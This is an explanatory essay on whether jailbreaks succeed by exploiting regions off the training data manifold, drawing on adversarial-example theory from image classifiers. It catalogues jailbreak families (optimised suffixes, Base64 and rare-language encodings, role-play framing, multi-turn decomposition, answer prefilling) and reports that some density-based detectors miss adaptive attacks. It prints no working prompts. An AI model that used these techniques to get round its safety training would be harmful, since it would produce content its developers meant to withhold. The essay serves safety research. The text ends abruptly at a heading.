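# Whether jailbreak prompts exploit unconstrained regions off the training data manifold

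## The claim and the terms it depends on

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. One common explanation of why jailbreaks work is geometric. Training examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. On this explanation, training teaches the model when to refuse in that part but does not constrain its behavior elsewhere, so an attacker who finds an input far enough from the examples may get an answer. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, apply this idea to the model's internal state, which they say jailbreaks push past a "safety boundary" and into "an unmonitored space where harmful content can be generated".

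Image researchers proposed this idea before chatbots existed, to account for adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier mislabels them. They suggested that these pictures lie just off the surface that real pictures occupy. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) traces this "off-manifold assumption" to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and reports evidence against it.

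### Pretraining, safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) documents a corpus that includes about 4.28 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with large amounts of source code from GitHub. Later, in safety training, developers fine-tune the model on human preferences or on feedback from another AI so that it refuses certain categories of request.

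Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that safety training uses less data, and less varied data, than pretraining. They propose two ways safety training can fail. In mismatched generalisation, it does not extend to inputs that the model learned to handle in pretraining. In competing objectives, the training to refuse conflicts with the training to follow instructions or continue text.

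Jailbreaks come in many forms, but five families cover most of them:

- An optimised suffix is a machine-searched string, usually gibberish, that the attacker appends to a harmful request.
- Encodings and rare languages keep the content of the request and change its written form, by means of a cipher, say, or a translation into a language with little text online.
- A semantic jailbreak is fluent prose that frames the request as something else, such as role-play, fiction or a persuasive appeal.
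- Multi-turn decomposition spreads the request over several messages, each milder than the whole.
- An attacker can also supply the opening words of the answer, or tell the model to begin with them, so that a refusal would be an odd way to continue.

These jailbreak families differ in how unusual their inputs look, which matters for a theory about unusual inputs. Hardly anyone would type an optimised suffix by accident, whereas a single message from a multi-turn attack may look like an ordinary question.

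Researchers score attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated evaluator judges to have obtained the harmful answer. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated evaluators on the same human-labelled responses. On one dataset, the evaluators' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. Success rates from papers that use different evaluators are therefore only roughly comparable.

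### Manifold, codimension and density

If data points are beads on a bent wire hanging in a room, one number, the distance along the wire, fixes each bead's position. The wire is a one-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional space. Its codimension is 3 − 1 = 2, the number of independent directions in which a point can leave the wire. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines the codimension of a *k*-dimensional manifold in a *d*-dimensional space as *d* − *k*. The manifold hypothesis is the observation that real data often lie on or near manifolds of high codimension. For example, a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and nearly all the points in that space look like static.

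Suppose now that the beads on the left half of the wire are red, those on the right half are blue, and a classifier must divide the whole room between the two colours. Any sheet that cuts the wire where the colours meet classifies every bead correctly, whatever its tilt. But a point a few centimetres off the wire can fall on the red side of one such sheet and the blue side of another. With higher codimension, there are more ways to tilt the sheet and more directions that lead off the wire.

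A point is either on a manifold or off it, but most measurements use a graded quantity instead. Density is how much probability a distribution places around a point. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlikely to have come from a stated reference distribution. Having low density differs from being unusual in two ways.

The first problem is that density depends on how the data are represented. For example, a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x* has density 1.8 at *x* = 0.9 and 0.2 at *x* = 0.1. If the same events are recorded as *x*², the density is 1 everywhere. If they are recorded as *x*⁴, the order reverses, and the density is about 0.6 at the point where *x* = 0.9 and 50 at the point where *x* = 0.1. An invertible change of scale *f* divides the density at each point by the local stretching, |*f*′(*x*)|, so it can change which points have the higher density. Le Lan and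 Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a suitable change of representation can give the points any density levels. Even a perfect estimate of density therefore cannot identify anomalies until someone has justified the choice of representation.

Their argument concerns continuous spaces, so it applies to the vectors inside a model but not to text, because strings are discrete and relabelling them doesn't change their probabilities. Each extra token in a string multiplies its probability by another number below one, so long prompts are improbable merely because they are long. Researchers therefore usually report perplexity, which averages over tokens and is high for surprising text.

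In high dimensions, a point can also have high density without being typical. A standard bell-curve distribution in 4,096 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 64 units (the square root of 4,096) away. The region where samples almost always fall is called the typical set, and here it is a thin shell that excludes the centre. A test that flags low-density inputs would therefore miss an input at the centre, even though the distribution almost never produces anything like it.

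### The space and the reference distribution

"Off the manifold" is an incomplete description of a prompt unless we specify the space in which the prompt is a point and the distribution that defines what is normal there.

A prompt is a string of tokens. The model's first layer replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table, called the token's input embedding. Every later layer computes further vectors, called activations, which also depend on the surrounding text. A prompt can be unusual in one of these spaces and ordinary in another. Every token in a text prompt has an embedding from the table, so only the combination of tokens can be unusual. Someone who alters the pixels of an image doesn't face this restriction. The activations for an unusual combination of tokens may or may not be unusual themselves. A garbled string might produce activations near those of ordinary prompts if the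 layers extract an ordinary meaning from it.

Three reference distributions for what counts as normal come up often: pretraining text, the prompts in safety training, and ordinary user traffic. Whether a harmful request written in Base64 counts as normal depends on which one is used. Base64 represents arbitrary data as text, using four characters for every three bytes. *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017) describes its wide use for embedding images in web pages and binary data in JSON and XML files. A model trained on much of the web has presumably seen a lot of Base64, though more often as encoded images than as encoded English sentences.

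Wei and colleagues found that Base64-encoded requests got harmful answers from GPT-4. They think large models likely learn the encoding in pretraining, and that safety training likely contains no inputs so unnatural, which would make these requests "far out-of-distribution" for the training that teaches refusal. Both claims are plausible, but the researchers measured neither. Such requests are probably rare in user traffic too, since few people type their questions in Base64, although a service for programmers would see more of them than a homework helper. The format is therefore probably familiar from pretraining but rare in both safety training and user traffic.

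Plain rewording raises the same issue. Some models that refuse a request will answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call these "in-distribution exploits" and a few paragraphs later place them "just outside the distribution observed during training". Both descriptions are right, because the first refers to natural language, which includes these rewordings, and the second refers to the examples the model trained on.

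The claim that jailbreaks lie off the manifold has nine versions, one for each pairing of three spaces with three distributions. Evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for the others.

### Whether token embeddings form a manifold at all

A more basic question is whether the objects being described form a manifold at all. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this for the embedding tables of four open models. On a smooth surface of dimension *k*, the number of data points within distance *r* of a given point grows roughly as *r* to the power *k*, so the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of *r* is roughly a straight line with slope *k*. For each token, their null hypothesis is that its neighbourhood is a manifold without sharp curvature. They reject this hypothesis if the slope changes by a statistically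 significant amount.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject the manifold hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

That is only about one token in a thousand, but the test doesn't show that the other 99.9% satisfy the hypothesis, because a failure to reject is uninformative. The dimension estimates count against the hypothesis at least as much. In Mistral 7B, a quarter of tokens have a local dimension of 9 or less at small distances and another quarter have 220 or more, whereas a connected manifold has a single dimension throughout. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) also reports a range of intrinsic dimensions across tokens. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) describes the token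 space as a stratified manifold, meaning pieces of different dimension joined together, with abrupt changes from one piece to the next.

The test is valid only at distances below the "reach" of the surface, a quantity that shrinks as curvature grows. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a very crumpled manifold could still fit the data. The test also covers only single tokens, not the space of whole prompts or the space of activations. Robinson and colleagues predict less stable responses to prompts that contain irregular tokens, but they leave the experiments on responses to future work.

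Even so, the result shows that "the manifold" of text is an imprecise phrase, because the codimension, or number of directions leading off the manifold, depends on the scale of measurement. For Llemma 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, the median local dimension is 4,096 at small distances and 11 at larger ones, so the codimension is either zero or 4,085. The explanation of jailbreaks can still hold, because it requires only a distribution that puts most of its probability in some places and little in others, not a smooth surface. For text, "off the manifold" is best read as shorthand for low density under a specified distribution.

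### Four claims in one explanation

In those terms the explanation comes apart into four claims.

- A. Jailbreaks lie in low-density regions.
- B. Refusal is undetermined in those regions, because training never settled it.
- C. Jailbreaks succeed because refusal is undetermined there.
- D. A detector of low-density inputs would therefore stop them.

Claim A is the easiest to test once the space and the reference distribution are fixed. Successful jailbreaks that are as probable as everyday prompts would count against it. Published accounts are inconsistent about where jailbreaks lie. Gao and colleagues refer to an "unmonitored space" in their text, but their caption to a plot of the same activations describes jailbreaks as shifting into "the benign space". These descriptions may conflict, because an unmonitored region might be empty, while the benign region contains many prompts. *Defending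 Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) has the same ambiguity. It repeats the phrase about unmonitored space, then describes jailbreak prompts as drifting, layer by layer, into the neighbourhood of benign ones. If jailbreaks do end up near benign prompts, claim A is false for the later layers with benign prompts as the reference.

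"Undetermined" in claim B can mean two things. The first is that a single model sometimes refuses a given prompt and sometimes answers it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats refusal as a probability and estimates it by repeatedly sampling answers to the same prompt, using GPT-4o mini and 100 harmful requests. It starts from a weak prior expectation that each probability is close to 0 or 1. A jailbreak with a refusal rate near one half would be a clear case of this first sense. The second is that training did not settle how the model would respond, so one model might answer a jailbreak every time while another, trained on the same data from a different random start, would refuse every time. This second sense matches the tilting sheets, and testing it takes several training runs. If all the resulting models gave the harmful answer, that would count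 against B, because training would have fixed the outcome, though in the wrong direction. A defender of B could fairly reply that the models share a learning algorithm and might extrapolate alike where the data don't constrain them, but then the outcome would no longer be a matter of chance.

Checking whether prompts transfer between models is an easier but rougher version of the same test. Hu and colleagues distinguish data-specific prompts, which are likely to draw harmful responses under the distribution of real text, from model-specific prompts, which exploit one model. They expect data-specific prompts to transfer, since different models train on much the same text. In their experiments, attacks transferred from Llama 3 8B to five other models far better when they were sampled from a generative model of text than when they were optimised suffixes. Claim B therefore seems more likely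 to hold for gibberish suffixes than for natural wording.

Claim C is about causes, so a pair of equally unusual prompts with different outcomes would be evidence against it. Wei and colleagues report a pair close to this. One of their attacks specifies how the answer must begin, and when they replaced that opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The altered prompt is about as unusual as the original, so being unusual can't by itself explain the difference.

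Other explanations of jailbreaks also count against C. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) find evidence that effective jailbreaks weaken the model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. A model in that state may be misclassifying the request as harmless and then applying a rule it learned thoroughly, which is to answer harmless questions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines jailbreaking without reference to density, as "a failure of invariance" in which the output changes when a prompt's surface form changes but its intent does not.

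Attacks that a density detector misses would count against claim D, and so would harmless prompts that it flags. Zhang and colleagues look for both by testing detectors on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, and on pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless but contain words associated with harm. One detector, set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, caught almost none of the adaptive attacks. But it compares activations with a "refusal" direction and doesn't measure density, so the result bears on D only by analogy. Their own detector is more relevant to D because it learns the usual path of harmless prompts through the layers and flags departures from it. It caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one model.

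Claim D is also less closely connected to the other three than "therefore" implies. If jailbreaks are unusual, a filter might catch them regardless of why they work, so D could be true even if B and C are false. And A, B and C could all be true while D is false, because many harmless prompts are unusual too, such as a pasted error log, a question in a language with few speakers, or a page of shorthand.

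## How training can leave a classifier undetermined away from its data

Many decision boundaries, at different angles to the data manifold, separate the two classes of training examples. Which one a classifier learns depends on the training algorithm as well as the examples. We can work out exactly how the simplest kind of classifier behaves away from the data.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. The total, *w*·*x*, is the score, and its sign is the predicted class. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the training error fastest. For a training input *x* with label *y* (either +1 or −1), and an error *L* that depends on *y*(*w*·*x*), each step is

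*w* ← *w* − *η* *L*′(*y* *w*·*x*) *y* *x*

where *η* sets the step size. Everything in front of the final *x* is a single number, so the change in the weights is a multiple of *x*. After any number of steps, the weights equal the starting weights plus some combination of the training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, no combination of them points out of it. The part of *w* perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps the random value it had before training.

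Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates, the data lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, and each starting weight has variance 1/1,000. The part of *w* that training leaves untouched covers 990 dimensions, so its expected squared length is 0.99 and its length is about 0.995. If the model classifies an input correctly with a score of 1, moving that input a distance *s* directly against the untouched part lowers the score by 0.995*s*, so any step longer than about 1.005 flips the class. If the coordinates of a typical input are around 1 in size, its length is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the step is only about 3% of that.

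A random perpendicular step of the same length barely changes the score. The score changes by only about 0.03 per unit of distance, so a random step would have to be about as long as the input itself to flip the model. The attack also fails on a second model trained on the same data from a different random start. That model has its own untouched part, which is nearly perpendicular to the first one's, so the step that flips the first model changes the second model's score by about 0.03. This is claim B in its stronger sense, that chance rather than training determined the response.

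Real data rarely lie exactly in a subspace, but the result weakens only gradually as the data spread outside it. With squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight's distance from its best-fitting value by (1 − *ηv*), where *η* is the learning rate and *v* is the variance of the data in that direction. After 1,000 steps with *η* = 0.01, about 0.004% of the initial error remains in a direction of variance 1, while more than 99.99% remains in a direction of variance one millionth.

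### Weight decay, small starting weights and nonlinear networks

Two common training choices, weight decay and small starting weights, remove most of the problem. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, and training on the data restores only the part of the weights inside the subspace. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the part outside the subspace falls to 0.7% of its original length after 50,000 steps. An attacker then needs a step of about 149 to cancel a score of 1, which is nearly five times the length of the input. Small starting weights have a similar effect. If their standard deviation is 1/1,000 instead of about 1/32, the attacker needs a step of about 32. If the weights start at zero, moving off the subspace has no effect on the score.

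The data are equally uninformative about the off-subspace directions in all these cases, but the training algorithm's default differs. So a lack of data in some region doesn't by itself make a classifier's behavior there arbitrary.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a simple nonlinear network. Each of its *m* hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the input and replaces negative results with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Training changes only the hidden neurons' weights, and each update is again a multiple of the input, so the parts of those weights perpendicular to the data keep their starting values. They prove that, with standard starting weights, the output's gradient perpendicular to the data almost certainly has length at least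 √(*kℓ*/2*md*), where *k* neurons are active on the input and *ℓ* of the *d* dimensions are perpendicular to the data. With 990 perpendicular dimensions out of 1,000 and half the neurons active, this lower bound is about 0.5.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that a short step flips the class, because neurons switch on and off along the way. A further theorem bounds the step needed to flip the class, using one perpendicular direction that works for any input in the subspace. But it requires the number of perpendicular dimensions, *ℓ*, to be at least 32(*m* − 1)log(*m*²*d*), so with 990 of them it covers networks of at most four hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their proof technique. The bound is also loose. For a score of 1, if a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the other class, it is about 45, which is longer than a typical input. The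 theorem becomes informative only in larger spaces, because inputs get longer as the dimension grows but the bound does not.

Their experiments suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to such small networks. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto 32 of 784 dimensions. When they shrank the first layer's starting weights, attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger steps, but attacks within it were almost unaffected. They leave open whether the theorems extend to curved manifolds.

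### Codimension and the tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell allow the manifold to curve and ask how much of the space near the data the training examples constrain. They assume that each class lies on its own smooth manifold, with a gap between the classes. An attacker may pick any point on a manifold, not only a training point, and move it by up to a distance *ε*. A robust classifier must therefore be correct throughout a tube of radius *ε* around each manifold. This tube has all *d* dimensions of the surrounding space, even if the manifold has only *k*.

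A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training inputs and then train the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model this as a guarantee of correctness inside a ball around each training point. They prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube covered by balls of radius *ε* falls towards zero as the codimension grows. For example, if the manifold is flat and 10-dimensional in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the training points lie on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the whole manifold, then by their formula the balls cover less than one billionth of the tube.

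Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer surface. With codimension 990, half the volume is more than 0.9993*ε* from the manifold. At that distance, a ball centred on a training point extends less than 0.04*ε* to either side, so it covers little there beyond what is directly above the point.

That result is about what training guarantees. A network that is correct inside the balls may well be correct between them too, but the training condition doesn't force it to be. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this guarantee with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. For two parallel flat pieces of manifold, they prove that the ball-based guarantee needs at least 2 to the power *k*/2 times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier does, which is a factor of 32 for *k* = 10.

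Their experiments followed the same pattern. On two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension, ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool, while a nearest-neighbour classifier got essentially all the same attacked points right. On two parallel planes, adversarial training with 6,498 points still gave a less robust classifier than nearest neighbours with 450. An attack built specifically for nearest neighbours did fool that classifier on handwritten digits, so it is not a universal remedy. But high codimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable; the learning algorithm must also extrapolate badly into the extra directions.

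### Tilted boundaries and dimpled ones

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute neural networks' poor extrapolation to overfitting. They measure a classifier's vulnerability by how far its boundary tilts away from the one midway between the average members of the two classes. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary barely reduces accuracy. For example, suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but it brings the boundary very close to most of the data.

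They tested this with a linear classifier (a support vector machine) that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Error on new digits was lowest at intermediate penalties. With weak penalties, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly by relying on low-variance directions, but did worse on new ones.

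The boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits didn't vary at all, because such directions can't help separate training examples. Tilting is therefore a different mechanism from leftover starting weights, which training never changed. Tilting happens when training sets weights by fitting noise. The difference matters for claim B because an overfitted response may be wrong and fragile, but the training examples did influence it.

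Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem. They hoped that suitable regularisation might fix it, but their own results show that such regularisation is hard to find. After they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the best-performing penalty still gave a tilt of about 90 degrees, and perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed the class. A penalty on weights depends on the units of the input, much as density does. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, where it succeeds, does so because it removes the tilt.

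Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a different shape for the boundary. They trained a small network on data resembling a horizontal sheet of red and blue points halfway up a room. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the red points and rising slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. An attacker can therefore cross it by moving any point a short way up or down.

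On this account, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the manifold. Then, more slowly, it develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough to classify examples confidently because the score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. That fits the two phases, although distance alone can't show that the boundary has dimples.

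Boundary tilting treats vulnerability as a symptom of overfitting, so the right regularisation penalty should reduce strong adversarial examples and improve accuracy on new data. In the dimpled model, vulnerability is a by-product of successful training, because steep perpendicular gradients make the data easier to fit. Flattening those gradients should therefore make training harder and reduce accuracy. The two explanations overlap locally, as Shamir and colleagues note that their boundary looks tilted if one zooms in on the space between two points of opposite classes.

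The dimpled model also differs from the linear derivation in that training actively changes the classifier off the manifold. This is partly because the sheet sits at a height of 0.5, which gives every training point a nonzero vertical coordinate, so gradient descent changes the vertical weights. If the sheet passed through the origin at height zero, the vertical weights in the first layer would stay at their starting values. Tilted and dimpled boundaries both suggest that adversarial images should lie mostly off the manifold, but the measurements are mixed.

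### Real features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain faint patterns that predict the class, that networks learn these patterns because they are predictive, and that attackers alter them. The paper rejects the assumption that the classifier has gone wrong away from its training data.

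"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label *y*, meaning that *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust.

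The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture that is plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

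| How they chose the new label | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| No change (ordinary training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%, and under the fixed rule a network that learned only what people can see would score even lower, since it would call every dog a cat. The network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that holds for real photographs.

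Weights left over from initialization can't produce this result. If an attacker moves training inputs along a direction that training left unchanged in a linear model, and relabels them, a new model trained on them can learn to use that direction. But ordinary test inputs have no component along it, so what the new model learned there doesn't help classify them.

The features account also explains why adversarial images made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial images made for the original network fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

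Shamir and colleagues have a geometric reply. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a small distance below the cats and the same distance above the dogs. The attack moves each cat down through the boundary and labels it "dog", and moves each dog up and labels it "cat". A second network must put its boundary just above the lowered cats and just below the raised dogs, which is where the first network's boundary was. It will therefore classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly, and the explanation doesn't rely on features. The argument is ingenious but schematic, and it assumes that the second boundary follows the displaced images as closely as the first followed the originals. Shamir and colleagues also list transfer between different networks as the main problem they haven't solved. They regard the two accounts as complementary, with off-manifold directions serving as the non-robust features.

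*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial images behave as if they exploit weights that training left undetermined. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained from different random starts. With perturbation size measured by Euclidean distance, 1.7% of these also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 82.5% for a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network classified 2.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 33.2% for the standard attack. These perturbations apparently carried no information about real photographs.

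His more central objection is to the definition of a non-robust feature. He points out that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it everywhere on the data. In the linear example, adding the untouched weights to the trained ones changes no score on the data, so the combined feature remains useful, but a small step off the subspace can reverse it. Under the definition, an accident of initialisation then counts as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits such combinations, but answer that networks trained on the relabelled images could not have generalised if there were no other non-robust features. The case for real features therefore depends on the experiment rather than on the definition alone.

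Ilyas et al. replied to Nakkiran that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also say his result supports a link between features and transfer, since his perturbations didn't transfer to other models and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful.

Later work leaves room for both kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose, rather than patterns unrelated to anything a person would notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because truly useful features should be enough alone to learn good general-purpose representations.

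In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often adversarial images exploit quirks of one network rather than features that networks share. For each image, they checked whether the perturbation also had a meaningful effect on four other networks that differed only in their random starts. A sizable share of successful attacks exploited quirks of the attacked network when the perturbations were very small, but most exploited shared features when the perturbations were larger. Attacks that relied on quirks were also easier to undo. When the researchers designed attacks not to transfer and then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the images, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas standard adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think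 the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, which seems the best-supported position at present. On this view, "undetermined by training" describes some adversarial images well and others badly.

### What would have to hold for text

A prompt can only combine embeddings from a fixed table, so an attacker can use an unconstrained direction in embedding space only if some available sequence of tokens leads that way. Within the table, the closest analogue of an untouched weight is the embedding of a token that never occurs in training. If the model keeps separate tables for input and output, that token's input embedding receives no updates from the data, while the embeddings of common tokens do.

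The linear argument could still apply deeper in the network. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to any linear layer are combinations of the activations that enter it. A prompt could therefore exploit the part of the weights that training left unchanged if it produced activations unlike any in training. The exact form of the argument requires those activations to have a component that no training text produced, which is implausible after trillions of tokens of pretraining in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The approximate form, in which training barely adjusts the weights along directions where the activations vary little, is more realistic. Optimisers such as Adam complicate the argument because they rescale each weight's update separately, so the updates need not be combinations of the activations.

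In the linear example, the untouched weights were random, so the response off the data was random too. Safety training instead starts from a pretrained model, and whatever it fails to change keeps the behavior that earlier training produced, such as continuing the text or following the instruction. Safety training alone might therefore not determine whether the model refuses, but the outcome could still be quite predictable, because the model answers by default. Models with similar pretraining would tend to fail on the same prompts. This is closer to mismatched generalisation than to the random boundaries of the linear example.

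Text also has no obvious counterpart to the tube. A small enough change to an image doesn't change its correct label, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell can require the same answer throughout the tube. But adding a single token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a request. Defining robustness for prompts therefore requires specifying which rewritings preserve the intent, and distance in embedding space doesn't determine that. The assumption of a clean gap between classes is also doubtful, since requests range gradually from harmless to harmful.

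Finally, a jailbreak may replace the whole prompt. Off-manifold directions matter for images largely because the attacker has to stay close to the original, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie in one of those directions. Someone who can write any prompt can instead move along the manifold to another piece of ordinary prose. An optimised suffix might still exploit the quirks of one model, which is consistent with the poor transfer that Hu and colleagues found for suffixes. A request reworded into the past tense could succeed without such quirks, because the model may have learned to refuse partly on the basis of phrasing that usually accompanies harmful requests. That phrasing is predictive in the training data but easy to remove.

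## Whether adversarial images really leave the data manifold

To test claim A on images, researchers need to know where the data manifold is. Nobody knows this for real photographs, so researchers either build an artificial dataset with a manifold they chose or approximate the manifold of a real dataset. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) described the off-manifold assumption as widely accepted but cited only one earlier paper with experimental evidence for it.

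The experiments distinguish two kinds of classifier error. An off-manifold failure is a mistake on an input the data distribution would never produce, such as a digit with faint speckle across its blank background. An on-manifold error is a mistake on an input the distribution could produce, such as an oddly slanted 7. Such an error is the same kind of mistake that an ordinary test set measures, even if an attacker found it deliberately.

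### Errors on a sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; also known as *Adversarial Spheres*) uses a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. The data are random points on two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere each point is on. A perfect classifier exists, because distance from the centre is enough to separate the spheres.

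"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search for mistakes then moved data points in directions that made the network do worse, while keeping each point on its own sphere. Any error it found was thus a legitimate data point whose correct label hadn't changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors were too rare to show up in 20 million samples, yet almost every point had one nearby. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found none.

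Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that applies to every classifier, whatever its design. Let *μ* be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and *d* the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then *d* can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions. On a bell curve, 99% of the probability lies below 2.33 standard deviations, and √500 is about 22.4, so *d* is at most about 0.10. If the error rate falls ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, the limit only doubles, to about 0.21.

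Errors are furthest from other points when they form a round cap at one pole. On an ordinary globe, the average point is about 1.2 radii away from a cap covering 1% of the surface. But in 500 dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of only 0.045 radii, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface therefore extends down to a height of about 0.10 radii, which puts its edge close to almost every other point.

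The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all the measured distances were close to this limit. So the networks' errors were about as far away as they could be, given how many there were. On this dataset, a tiny error rate is enough to produce adversarial examples, even when the training data cover every region.

One of the three designs can only draw ellipsoid boundaries, which suits the task. When it was trained on a constant supply of new points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a fixed set of a million points, it got most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong, but the mistakes cancelled out for typical points, so it still made no errors on 20 million samples. It would misclassify only a point chosen to line up with the wrong axes.

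The result has two limits as a guide to photographs. First, each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one dimension leads off the manifold. The experiment shows that on-manifold errors can exist, but not where an unrestricted attack on a photograph would end up. Second, real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which allows errors to lie farther from most images. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Real networks are therefore much easier to fool than their error rates require, and off-manifold failures are an obvious possible explanation.

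### Letters and digits

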